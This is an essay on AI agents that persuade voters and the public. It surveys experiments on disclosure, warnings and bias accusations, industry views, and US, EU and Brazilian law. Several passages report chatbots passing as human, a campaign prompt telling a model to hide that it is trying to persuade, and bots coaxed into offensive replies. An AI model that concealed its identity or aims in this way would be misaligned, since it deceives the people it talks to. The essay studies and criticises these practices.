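Two equally persuasive agents with equal reach should roughly cancel each other out in the vote total, but not necessarily in each voter's mind. Suppose two opposing campaigns text the same million voters and each gets replies from 1.7 percent, or 17,000 people. If replying to one campaign were unrelated to replying to the other, only about 290 people would reply to both. The real number would be higher, because some people are more inclined to answer texts than others, but most of those who replied could still hear only one side.

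If a richer campaign talks to twice as many people as its rival with an equally good agent, it would still come out ahead, because the rival would cancel only half of its gain. Timing could also give one side an advantage, because the effects fade. A conversation that moves people by 8 points five weeks before an election might have an effect of 3 points by election day, while a rival's conversation the night before would keep nearly all of its 8-point effect. Both campaigns would therefore want to talk to voters in the last few days, when voters would also be getting the most texts and might be least willing to answer.

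The side with the more persuasive model could also win. In the minimum wage experiment, the most and least persuasive of the four models mentioned earlier differed by about 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to the same models, the companies that make them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

It is less obvious whether agents would favor the side that already has more support. Suppose 600,000 voters lean toward candidate A and 400,000 toward candidate B, and each candidate's agent talks with 2 percent of both groups. If each agent wins over 3 percent of the opposing voters it talks with, A gains 240 people and B gains 360, because B has more people to convert. B's net gain of 120 voters cuts A's lead by 240, since A loses those same 120.

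Getting supporters to vote helps the more popular candidate in this example, whereas persuasion helps the less popular one. If each agent raises turnout among its own side's voters by 2.5 percentage points, A gains 300 votes and B gains 200. B still does better overall with these figures, but that could reverse if a campaign's supporters often stay home.

Having the truth on its side might also give one side an advantage, but probably only if someone requires the AI to be truthful, as researchers did when they had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories. Such a rule would give either side less of an advantage in a political dispute where both have plenty of true things to say.

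Rival agents could also change how voters feel about each other's candidates. Commenting on the election study in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Argyle said that a chatbot makes people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own. If that holds when both campaigns use agents, each side's voters might become less hostile to the other side, even if few people switched. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports a compatible result from one of two experiments, which covered the Ukraine war and immigration. Conversations with AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted for a month. But a campaign's agent might attack the other candidate instead of praising its own, which could increase hostility.

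### Warnings and accusations of bias

A short warning can also make people harder to persuade, even if they never hear from a rival agent. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a warning before they talked with a model that was trying to change their political views. The warning was that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate".

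In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warning reduced the change in people's answers by 48 percent, with a margin from 37 to 60 percent. This was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not moved people very far on some topics.

The warning's true protective effect could be somewhat larger than measured. The models nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without being persuaded. Some of the change that Orchinik and Rand measured may therefore not have been persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented it. On the other hand, people who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might be reluctant to admit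 that it changed their mind, which would make the warning look more protective than it was.

In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The general warning's effect seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which announcing that the AI would try to change people's minds did not clearly weaken it. But that test was too small to rule out a reduction of nearly half in the AI's persuasive effect. Besides announcing an aim, the warning also gave people a reason to doubt what the model said. The conversations in *Just the Facts* were about conspiracy theories, on which the evidence is much more one-sided than on housing policy.

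The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so it seems possible to make people warier of persuasion without putting them off AI. But participants read it immediately before the conversation, and Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the protection lasts. Someone who had heard the same lesson at school a year earlier might not think of it when a campaign texted them.

An accusation of political bias works similarly, but it can protect false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans who held economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants take jobs from natives one for one. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added a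 photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

The strongest version made the corrections 28 percent less effective. Among people who firmly held a misconception, 22 percent completely reversed their view after seeing the accusation, compared with 34 percent of those who saw no message. People who saw the accusation wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest. They also became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted it slightly less in general, which did not happen with Orchinik and Rand's warning.

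A party that can't match its opponent's agent could tell its supporters that the agent's model favors the other side. Democrats and Republicans both became harder to persuade after such a message, with no clear difference between them. But nearly three quarters of ChatGPT's effect remained after even the strongest accusation, so this tactic would more likely reduce the agent's effect than eliminate it.

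Neither defense depends on whether the AI is telling the truth. ChatGPT was presenting the consensus among economists, so the accusation made accurate information less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand say that future research should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more skeptical of everything. If a health service uses an honest agent to talk with parents about a vaccine, a general warning about AI persuasion might keep the agent from convincing some of them.

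## Whether people must be told they are talking to an AI

Orchinik and Rand's warning came from researchers, but an operator also gives people a kind of warning when it discloses its agent's purpose. Operators therefore have a reason to disclose as little as possible. Most of the debate has been about disclosing that the speaker is an AI. In typed conversations, this usually has little effect on how persuasive the agent is, while disclosing its purpose can make it much less persuasive.

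### What an agent can hide

An agent can hide that it is an AI, who runs it, what it wants, and what it knows about the person. Suppose a voter named Maria gets this text:

> Hi Maria, I'm Sam, an AI assistant. Do you have a minute to talk about schools?

The text is honest about Sam being an AI. It leaves out that Dana Reed's campaign for state senate runs Sam, that Sam's job is to win Maria's vote, and that the campaign chose schools because its records list two children at her address. Maria could easily think that Sam works for the school district. A fuller version might be:

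> Hi Maria, I'm an AI assistant for Dana Reed's state senate campaign. I'd like to persuade you to vote for Dana. Our records show that you have school-age children. Can we talk about schools?

This is about twice as long but still short enough for a text. The sentence about her children might unsettle Maria, which is probably why a campaign would rather leave it out.

### Whether an AI label weakens persuasion

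Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it posed as an invented teacher named "Nicole". The difference was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, and 0.018 points five weeks later. Since the conversations moved people by about 0.36 points, pretending to be human could have changed the initial effect by at most about a fifth.

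This result would mean less if people had realised they were talking to an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, and the researchers described it either as an AI or as an "expert". Of those told it was an expert, 45 percent later described it as a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The description made no detectable difference to how far people changed their minds, even after the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI.

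Labels on written messages have had similarly little effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that the argument came from an expert AI model, that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its source. The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (margin from −1.7 to +2.0). Older people responded somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. Calling the model an expert may have made its argument more persuasive, and a campaign's label would probably be less flattering.

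Labels do so little partly because people often already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive model about one of 60 policies. Some saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. The conversation moved people by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without. In every group, 98 or 99 percent knew they had talked with an AI, and nearly 30 percent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

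A text from an unknown number gives people fewer clues that it comes from an AI than a chat window in a survey does. According to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, people generally assume that everyday messages come from a human unless something indicates otherwise. A radio host in Brisbane talked for several minutes with "Daniel", a real estate agent's cold caller, before realizing that it was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). A label would tell people more in such texts and calls than it did in the British experiment, so it might also have a larger effect.

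### When pretending to be human helps

In one experiment on health beliefs, a chatbot was clearly more persuasive when it passed as human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the US and UK who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID conspiracy theory they believed. People who knew they were talking with an AI became about 7 points less confident in the theory, compared with about 13 points for those who thought they were talking with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

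To make the AI pass as human, the researchers delayed its replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in that group may have been more trusting than average. However, the excluded people had started out about as confident in their theories as those who remained.

Participants saw the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, and this seemed to explain much of the difference. If so, a campaign might gain less by passing its AI agent off as a human volunteer, because people don't expect campaign volunteers to be neutral.

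*Frontiers*, a 2019 paper, reports a contrary result from a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers got a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers did. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers who were told were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although only the disclosure had changed.

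*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a much smaller loss in a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers. A truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot called drivers to offer them work. Disclosing at the start that it was a chatbot made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond. The possibility of work probably gave them a stronger reason to listen than people have when they get a sales call.

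It is unclear why these calls turned out so differently from the typed experiments. The sales chatbot was far less capable than current models, and customers had to spend money rather than report an opinion on a slider. People answering a sales call can also reply as briefly as they like, whereas participants in paid studies usually have to write several messages. In the sales study, hang-ups alone did not explain the result, so some customers who stayed on the line must also have been harder to persuade.

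In studies where people type with a capable model, AI labels make little or no difference to most of them. For unexpected phone calls, the limited evidence suggests that labels reduce effectiveness by anywhere from a tenth to four fifths. No comparable experiment has tested a modern political phone agent like Ashley.

### What happens when the agent discloses its purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a much fuller disclosure on a third group, who saw the AI label and the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also gave the position the chatbot would defend and showed its instructions, including the one not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. A banner repeated the warning during the chat.

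This cut the effect to 6.3 points, about half the effect with the label alone. The chatbot was identical in both cases, because its server received no information about which card people had seen. People who saw the fuller card silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. The AI label alone had not caused either of these changes.

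An agent that is open about its aim might lose less than half of its persuasive effect. The card stated the chatbot's aim but also revealed that it had orders to hide it, which would make most people suspicious. The experiment can't separate these two effects. An agent that says "I'd like to persuade you to vote for Dana" has no such orders to reveal. In *Just the Facts*, simply announcing the aim did not clearly make the AI less persuasive, though that test was small.

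Naming the sponsor may also make an agent less persuasive, as the accusations of bias did in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Maria might react similarly if she learned that Sam works for a party she dislikes. None of these experiments tested what happens when an agent reveals the information it holds about someone.

### Who starts the conversation

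All the typed experiments recruited people who had already agreed to take part, so they are weak evidence of whether a disclosure would discourage people from replying. In the British experiment, 1,025 people reached a disclosure card and only 15 of them left before the chat began. Ten had seen the fuller card and five the plain label, too few to compare the two versions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people could ignore a real campaign.

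Some people find a conversation more appealing when they know they will be talking to an AI. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 608 American partisans to choose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period of contemplating their own death. Participants had to carry out their final choice. On average, they found a conversation with a human as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a conversation with an AI that represented a typical member of the other party.

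So an AI label might get more replies from voters who dread arguing with a stranger. But the AI in that experiment was meant to represent the other party's views, and participants had no reason to think it was trying to win their vote. They also had to choose between two things they disliked, whereas someone who gets a campaign text can ignore it.

The earlier texting estimates show how much the two effects could matter together. In the middle case, a campaign that texted a million people produced 78 lasting changes of mind. If disclosure reduces replies by 11 percent, as it did with the truck drivers, but leaves the conversations equally persuasive, the total falls to about 69. If the agent also discloses its purpose and this halves its effect, the total is about 35. If an AI label reduced the campaign's effect by the same proportion as it reduced the sales chatbot's, only about 16 would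 remain. A campaign could find out which figure is closest by randomly varying what its first text discloses and surveying everyone it texted, including those who never replied.

### How people judge outreach by AI

People can reply to a political campaign's AI and still think the campaign shouldn't be using one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it would use a human or an AI chatbot.

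The table shows how much each feature moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Judgment | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (could be chance) / −0.23 | 0.02 / −0.03 (both could be chance) |
| Threat to their freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
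| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid the campaign in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

Attempts to persuade people made them feel much more pressured than the use of AI did. But the use of AI increased agreement that "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" more than the persuasive aim did. People seem to object to AI outreach more because they find it improper than because they find it coercive.

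Using AI did not measurably change how willing people said they were to take part, so a campaign that looked only at its reply rate could miss the damage to its reputation. But willingness was already low, averaging 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, so it had less room to fall.

People thought worse of outreach that used AI even when it only gave information. In the UK, on several measures, AI lowered opinions of informational outreach more than of persuasive outreach. A nonpartisan group, such as an election office that uses an agent only to explain where to vote, might still face some of this disapproval.

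These reactions were to a short description of a campaign people disagreed with, on an issue they cared deeply about. People might mind less if their own party contacted them, or once they had found an AI useful.

### Whether honesty is owed even if it changes nothing

Some people think an agent should always say that it is an AI, whatever effect this has. People decide how long to talk and how much to reveal partly based on who is listening. A voter might tell a campaign volunteer about her son's trouble at school because she wants a person to understand. She has a reason to want to know whether she is talking to an AI, even if knowing wouldn't change her vote.

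In some experiments, labelling the AI did not make it less persuasive, which strengthens the case for disclosure. If an operator can disclose the AI without losing persuasiveness, it can't justify hiding it by saying that a good cause depends on doing so. Where hiding the AI does increase persuasion, the increase comes from people's false belief about who is speaking.

The COVID experiment is the hardest case for requiring disclosure. About 18 percent of people who thought they were talking to a human moved from belief to doubt, compared with 12 percent of those who knew it was an AI. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, a health service that disguised its agent could lead about 60 more people in every thousand to doubt a harmful belief. Someone who cares only about the immediate result might accept the lie for that reason.

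A health service would still be unwise to do this. It would be deceiving people who already suspect health authorities of deceiving them, and if they found out, they would have good evidence that they were right. Other patients might then doubt real social workers. Ballot and colleagues point out that their result gives malicious actors more reason to hide that their messages come from AI, which is also a reason for honest organizations to keep their own messages recognizable.

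Others think AI labels are too weak to protect anyone. The label on Sam's text would satisfy a rule that agents must identify themselves as AI, but Maria still would not know that Sam wanted her vote. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals a purpose, which an AI label does not reveal. They favor adding the agent's purpose and instructions to the label, on the model of European rules that require political advertisements to name their sponsor.

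This is a good argument for requiring more than a label, but not for dropping the label. Gallegos and colleagues say labels can still help people decide what to read, even if reducing persuasion shouldn't be the main reason for requiring them. A label also lets people who dislike talking to machines leave the conversation, whether or not it would have made them harder to persuade.

Fuller disclosures also have weaknesses. People may stop noticing them after repeated messages, and an operator can lie about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Outsiders could do some of the checking because, as Velez and colleagues observe, covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot says. A watchdog could pose as many different voters and see whether an agent that claims to be neutral keeps steering them toward one candidate. This would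 be harder with an agent that contacts only people on a private list.

### The dispute among texting companies

Companies that text voters for campaigns disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Josh Justice runs Peerly, which customers use to text voters person to person. "I don't think it's ethical to use generative A.I. to communicate with voters," Justice told NPR. Justice thinks campaigns that do it anyway should immediately tell voters they are talking to persuasive bots. A disclaimer makes the practice "a lot better", Justice said, but "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing".

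Justice seems to mean that texting was supposed to connect voters with people. If so, no label could fully answer the objection, because a labeled agent still isn't a person. Many voters apparently agree, since people in the outreach experiment knew what the campaign was using and still disapproved. But an AI agent can talk with people no volunteer would have had time for, and some of them may prefer that to hearing from no one.

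Tom Carroll of Convos, whose agents do the texting themselves, describes them as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". Both executives have a commercial interest in their positions. Peerly's business, for example, would suffer if AI agents replaced volunteers.

The companies' customers are less eager to discuss the tool. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce", and that it is "very muddy" how the public will see the tool. A campaign can have good reasons to hide its tactics from rivals, but it has much less reason to hide from voters that they are talking to an AI. If it fears that voters would object, it has a reason to tell them.

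### Bots that write as the candidate

Some companies train their bots to sound like a political candidate, according to NPR. The bot may simply use the candidate's positions and favorite phrases. But a voter could also get a text beginning "Hi, it's Dana Reed" and then have a conversation in which the candidate, Reed, takes no part.

A candidate can read a speech before giving it, but nobody approves a bot's replies before they go out. This difference weakens a defense that supporters could offer, that candidates have always used speechwriters and few people think a senator personally signs every letter. The bot might tell Maria "I'll vote against closing your school" when Dana has never heard of the school. Maria would then have what looks like a personal promise that Dana doesn't know about.

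Nathan Rifkin, co-head of the progressive texting company Scale to Win, worries about people who try to make a bot misbehave. Rifkin told NPR that they can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", which is worse when the bot writes in the candidate's voice. A screenshot of such a reply would look like something the candidate had written.

Writing in the first person also gives the candidate undeserved credit. In research described in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, people called the sender of a personal message "genuine" and "thoughtful" when they thought a human had written it, but "lazy" and "insincere" when they knew AI had generated the same text. If the bot writes "I was so moved by your story", Maria will probably think better of Dana for a feeling Dana never had.

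A campaign can avoid most of this by having the agent speak about the candidate in the third person. "Dana wants smaller classes" is as informative as "I want smaller classes" and doesn't suggest that Dana is typing. The agent could stick to positions the campaign has approved and let staff handle any request for a promise.

### What an agent should say when someone asks

An agent should at least say that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks. Even in an experiment that depended on deception, Ballot and colleagues told their model to admit to being an AI if anyone asked, and added a check to stop the system that made its replies sound human from removing the admission. "I'm part of Dana's team" would be a poor answer because, although arguably true, it invites the person to conclude that they are talking to a human.

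An agent should disclose that it is an AI without waiting to be asked. People who suspect nothing have no reason to ask, and the Brisbane radio host had already spent several minutes talking to "Daniel" before asking. In the sales experiment, disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of purchases, which might tempt companies to wait. But the agent then uses people's time and trust before they know what it is. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief, instead recommends disclosing before the conversation and making the bot more likable with humor, emojis and personalization.

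Sounding more human can make an agent more effective even after it has disclosed that it is an AI. In the trucking experiment, drivers responded better when a chatbot that had identified itself used filler words and interjections. These don't misstate what the agent is, but they may make people forget the disclosure. Ashley's metallic voice, by contrast, was meant to keep people aware that they were talking to an AI.

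People also need reminders that they are talking to an AI during long conversations. Santalucia says that people sometimes talk to Vector's agents for hours. The British experiment kept a banner on the screen throughout the chat. A text thread has no banner, so the agent would have to repeat the disclosure itself, especially when someone returns after several days or starts to confide in it.

People may also ask who is paying, what the agent knows about them, or whether it is trying to change their vote. The prompt that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took from the *Science* experiment told the model not to reveal that its goal was to persuade, so a campaign that copied it would be telling its agent to evade the last question. The campaign should delete that line and tell the agent to answer. If Maria asks whether she is talking to a person, Sam could reply, "No, I'm an AI working for Dana Reed's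 campaign, and I'm hoping to win your vote. Staff may read this later. Would you like one of them to call you?"

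## What laws, AI companies and messaging services permit

Answering that openly is good practice, but in most places the law requires only part of it. Suppose Dana Reed is running in California, and Eva Lahti, a candidate in Finland's parliamentary election in April 2027, hires the same company to run the same agent. The two campaigns face different rules, starting with the first message. The companies that supply the model and deliver the messages also have rules, some of them stricter than the law.

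### Texting a voter in California

The United States has no federal rules on AI in elections, and state laws follow no common pattern, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. Campaigns therefore have to work with laws written for other problems.

The main US federal law on text messages is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which requires consent for messages sent with an autodialer. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts people from a voter list therefore usually doesn't need their consent under this law.

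State law deals more with what the text must contain. NPR reported in July 2026 that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. New Jersey was considering a rule that would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information.

California's best-known law on bots, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a vote or a sale. It does not impose a general duty to disclose bots, but anyone who clearly discloses one is not liable under it. The law defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages. It also may not cover a health service's use of a bot to persuade people to get vaccinated, since vaccination is neither a vote nor a sale. Prosecutors seem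 to have rarely used the law.

A separate California law requires campaigns that pay for mass texts to name the committee behind them. Sam's shorter message to Maria, which mentioned AI but not Dana's campaign, would probably break that law.

### Calling the same voter

If Sam phones Maria's mobile and speaks the same words, the campaign needs her consent first. The 1991 law restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice is artificial, even when it can hold a conversation. Political calls to mobiles are not exempt. A campaign may make up to three such calls to a landline in 30 days without consent, if each call identifies the caller and offers a way to opt out.

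People who get unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Ten thousand such calls could cost Dana's campaign at least $5 million.

In the best-known enforcement case, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent New Hampshire voters a recorded call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the January 2024 primary. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for using an artificial voice. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

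The ruling has also been less secure since 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could now decide that the law doesn't cover conversational agents. That seems unlikely, since "artificial voice" describes Sam fairly well, but a campaign could argue that Congress meant only recordings.

### Choosing whom to contact in Finland

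Eva's campaign has a problem earlier, when it draws up its list of voters. The European Union's regulation on political advertising covers messages sent "by any means" on a candidate's behalf, including those a campaign sends itself. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

For online advertising, a campaign may use personal data to choose its audience only under three conditions:

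- It collected the data from the voter directly.
- The voter explicitly agreed to this use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- It does not profile people using sensitive data, such as their ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions.

Dana's campaign could use its records to pick schools as the topic for Maria. Eva's campaign could not do this online with records bought from a data company. It also could not guess people's politics from their public posts, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Under the regulation, making something public doesn't count as consent, and a guess about someone's politics is sensitive data even if it is wrong. The news site Pulse Z concludes that building a legal database of potential voters has become nearly impossible.

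Parties and nonprofits have an exemption for messages to members, former members and subscribers, but they lose it if they use personal data to decide who gets which message. Eva's party could send all its members the same newsletter, but it would lose the exemption if Sam opened by talking about schools to parents and pensions to retirees.

It is less clear whether an ordinary text message counts as online advertising. Even if it doesn't, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of data about people's political opinions. An older privacy directive also requires consent for marketing by text or automated call, though countries differ on whether campaigning counts as marketing.

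It is also unclear how rules written for advertisements apply to a conversation. For example, if a voter tells Sam that she is a nurse and Sam then talks about hospitals, Sam is using personal data to choose its message, but only data she has just volunteered.

These rules probably limit a campaign's reach more than its persuasiveness, since personal data about voters added little to persuasion in the experiments. A campaign that needs explicit consent before selecting people can't easily find the undecided voters it most wants to talk to.

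The regulation also keeps out foreign sponsors in the last three months before an election. During that time, companies may sell political advertising services only to EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote in that election, and EU organizations that foreigners don't control. An American group could not pay Sam's makers to help Eva in those months.

### What the agent must disclose in the EU

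The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies once Sam contacts a Finnish voter. Article 50 requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amendment in July delayed other parts of the Act but did not change this date.

The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. Here, the provider is the company that built Sam. If Eva's campaign built its own agent, the campaign would be the provider.

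Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI agent should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. "I'm Sam, an AI assistant" would satisfy the wording of Article 50, but Sam would also have to name Eva's campaign to meet the guidelines. Neither the article nor the guidelines require Sam to admit that it wants the voter's support. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

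Sam has to say at the start of a phone call that it is an AI. A distinctive tone, such as Ashley's metallic voice, isn't enough by itself, and neither is a notice in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant". Sam must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. The European Commission considers reminders necessary in some riskier conversations, for example with people who are in distress or becoming emotionally attached.

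The disclosure duty has few exceptions. A provider can skip the disclosure if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they were talking to an AI, but almost no agent that talks to the general public meets that test. Human review can also remove the duty, but people have to properly review the replies and send them as the voter's main contact, so having a volunteer who could step in at any time isn't enough.

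Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt too. A secret experiment like the one on Reddit could therefore fall outside this duty in the EU, though it would still have to comply with research ethics and data protection law.

If Sam tries to detect a caller's emotions from their voice, Eva's campaign must also tell the caller. The campaign would probably also have to label a clone of Eva's voice as a deepfake.

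Authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, which might not deter it if hiding the AI won it enough customers.

### When persuasion becomes illegal manipulation

Suppose Sam identifies itself properly but then tells a retired voter, falsely, that Eva's opponent plans to abolish pensions. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its current wording. To break the main ban, a system must do all of the following:

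- use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made
- cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to

Sam's lie could meet the first three conditions. The fourth is much harder to meet, because it isn't obvious that the voter, or anyone else, suffers significant harm when he votes for Eva instead of her opponent. Lies told to thousands of voters might harm a group, but a regulator would have to show how. European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* criticizes the official guidance on Article 5 for giving no concrete examples about elections.

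In the terms Akbulut and colleagues use, the article prohibits process harm only when outcome harm is also present or likely. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself will find this too weak. The article would permit an agent to exploit a widower's fear of dying alone to persuade him to get a flu vaccination, as long as the vaccination was good for him.

A second ban covers agents that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Grief isn't on that list, though the widower's age might be relevant. This ban also applies only if the agent causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

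The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for models trained to change people's minds, because they could learn harmful techniques that their makers never asked for.

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion". In its description, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a lawfully persuasive system may appeal to reason and emotions but explains its objectives and how it works. Personalized advertising isn't inherently manipulative, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. An agent that hides its aim doesn't fit the description of lawful persuasion, but it is illegal under Article 5 only if the other conditions are also met.

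The ban has applied since February 2025. But according to a report published by the Council of the EU, the rules for enforcing it would apply only from August 2026, and countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities. Neither Article 5 nor Article 50 has much of an enforcement record yet.

### Stricter EU rules from December 2027

The AI Act also classes AI intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which means companies may sell it only after assessing and reducing its risks. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes in this category a chatbot that talks with voters to win support for a candidate or policy, as Sam does.

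These rules would make Sam's makers identify the risks to people's fundamental rights, take measures against them and keep checking once the agent is in use. But the rules won't apply until after Eva's election. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the EU has moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The category doesn't cover AI that drafts slogans for a campaign's staff to review and deliver, or a neutral chatbot that an election authority runs to tell people where to vote. Vaccination and fundraising agents aren't election systems, so these particular rules don't affect them either.

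According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, draft guidelines treat a system the same way whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs it. They also seem to cover a general-purpose assistant if nothing stops it from giving voting advice. An assistant that helps people choose between candidates for an obscure office might therefore be classed as high-risk, although nobody built it to influence elections. The organization wants the final version, due by the end of 2026, to be clearer about this.

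### Brazil's direct limits on campaign bots

Brazil regulates campaign chatbots more directly than California or the EU. In February 2024, its electoral court required campaigns to label chatbots and banned them from using chatbots to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. The court's rules also forbid campaigning by telemarketing and sending mass messages to people who haven't consented.

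In Brazil, Sam could not call voters, mass-message strangers or write "Hi, it's Dana Reed". A judge there only has to establish who received a message and whom the bot claimed to be, not whether the message was manipulative. A candidate who uses deepfakes can lose their registration or their seat. In California, a bot that discloses it is a bot and writes in Dana's voice with her permission breaks no obvious rule.

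### The AI companies' own rules

The company that built Sam probably rents its language model from a larger AI company. If so, it has to follow that company's usage rules, which apply to customers everywhere, whatever the local law. The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as revised in autumn 2025 and Google's as revised in December 2024.

| Company | Political campaigning | Posing as a person |
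|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans impersonation |
| Anthropic | Allows political writing but bans deceptive uses and the targeting of voters | Bans passing AI off as human, and requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
| Google | Has no general ban, but forbids misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive | Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive |

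Under these rules, Dana's campaign could not run Sam on OpenAI's models. Anthropic would let the campaign use Claude to draft a speech on schools, but not to tailor messages to voters' profiles. Google's rules would allow Sam if it told the truth about itself and the election. Anthropic used to ban all campaign content, but relaxed the ban in 2025 because it had also blocked legitimate research and political writing.

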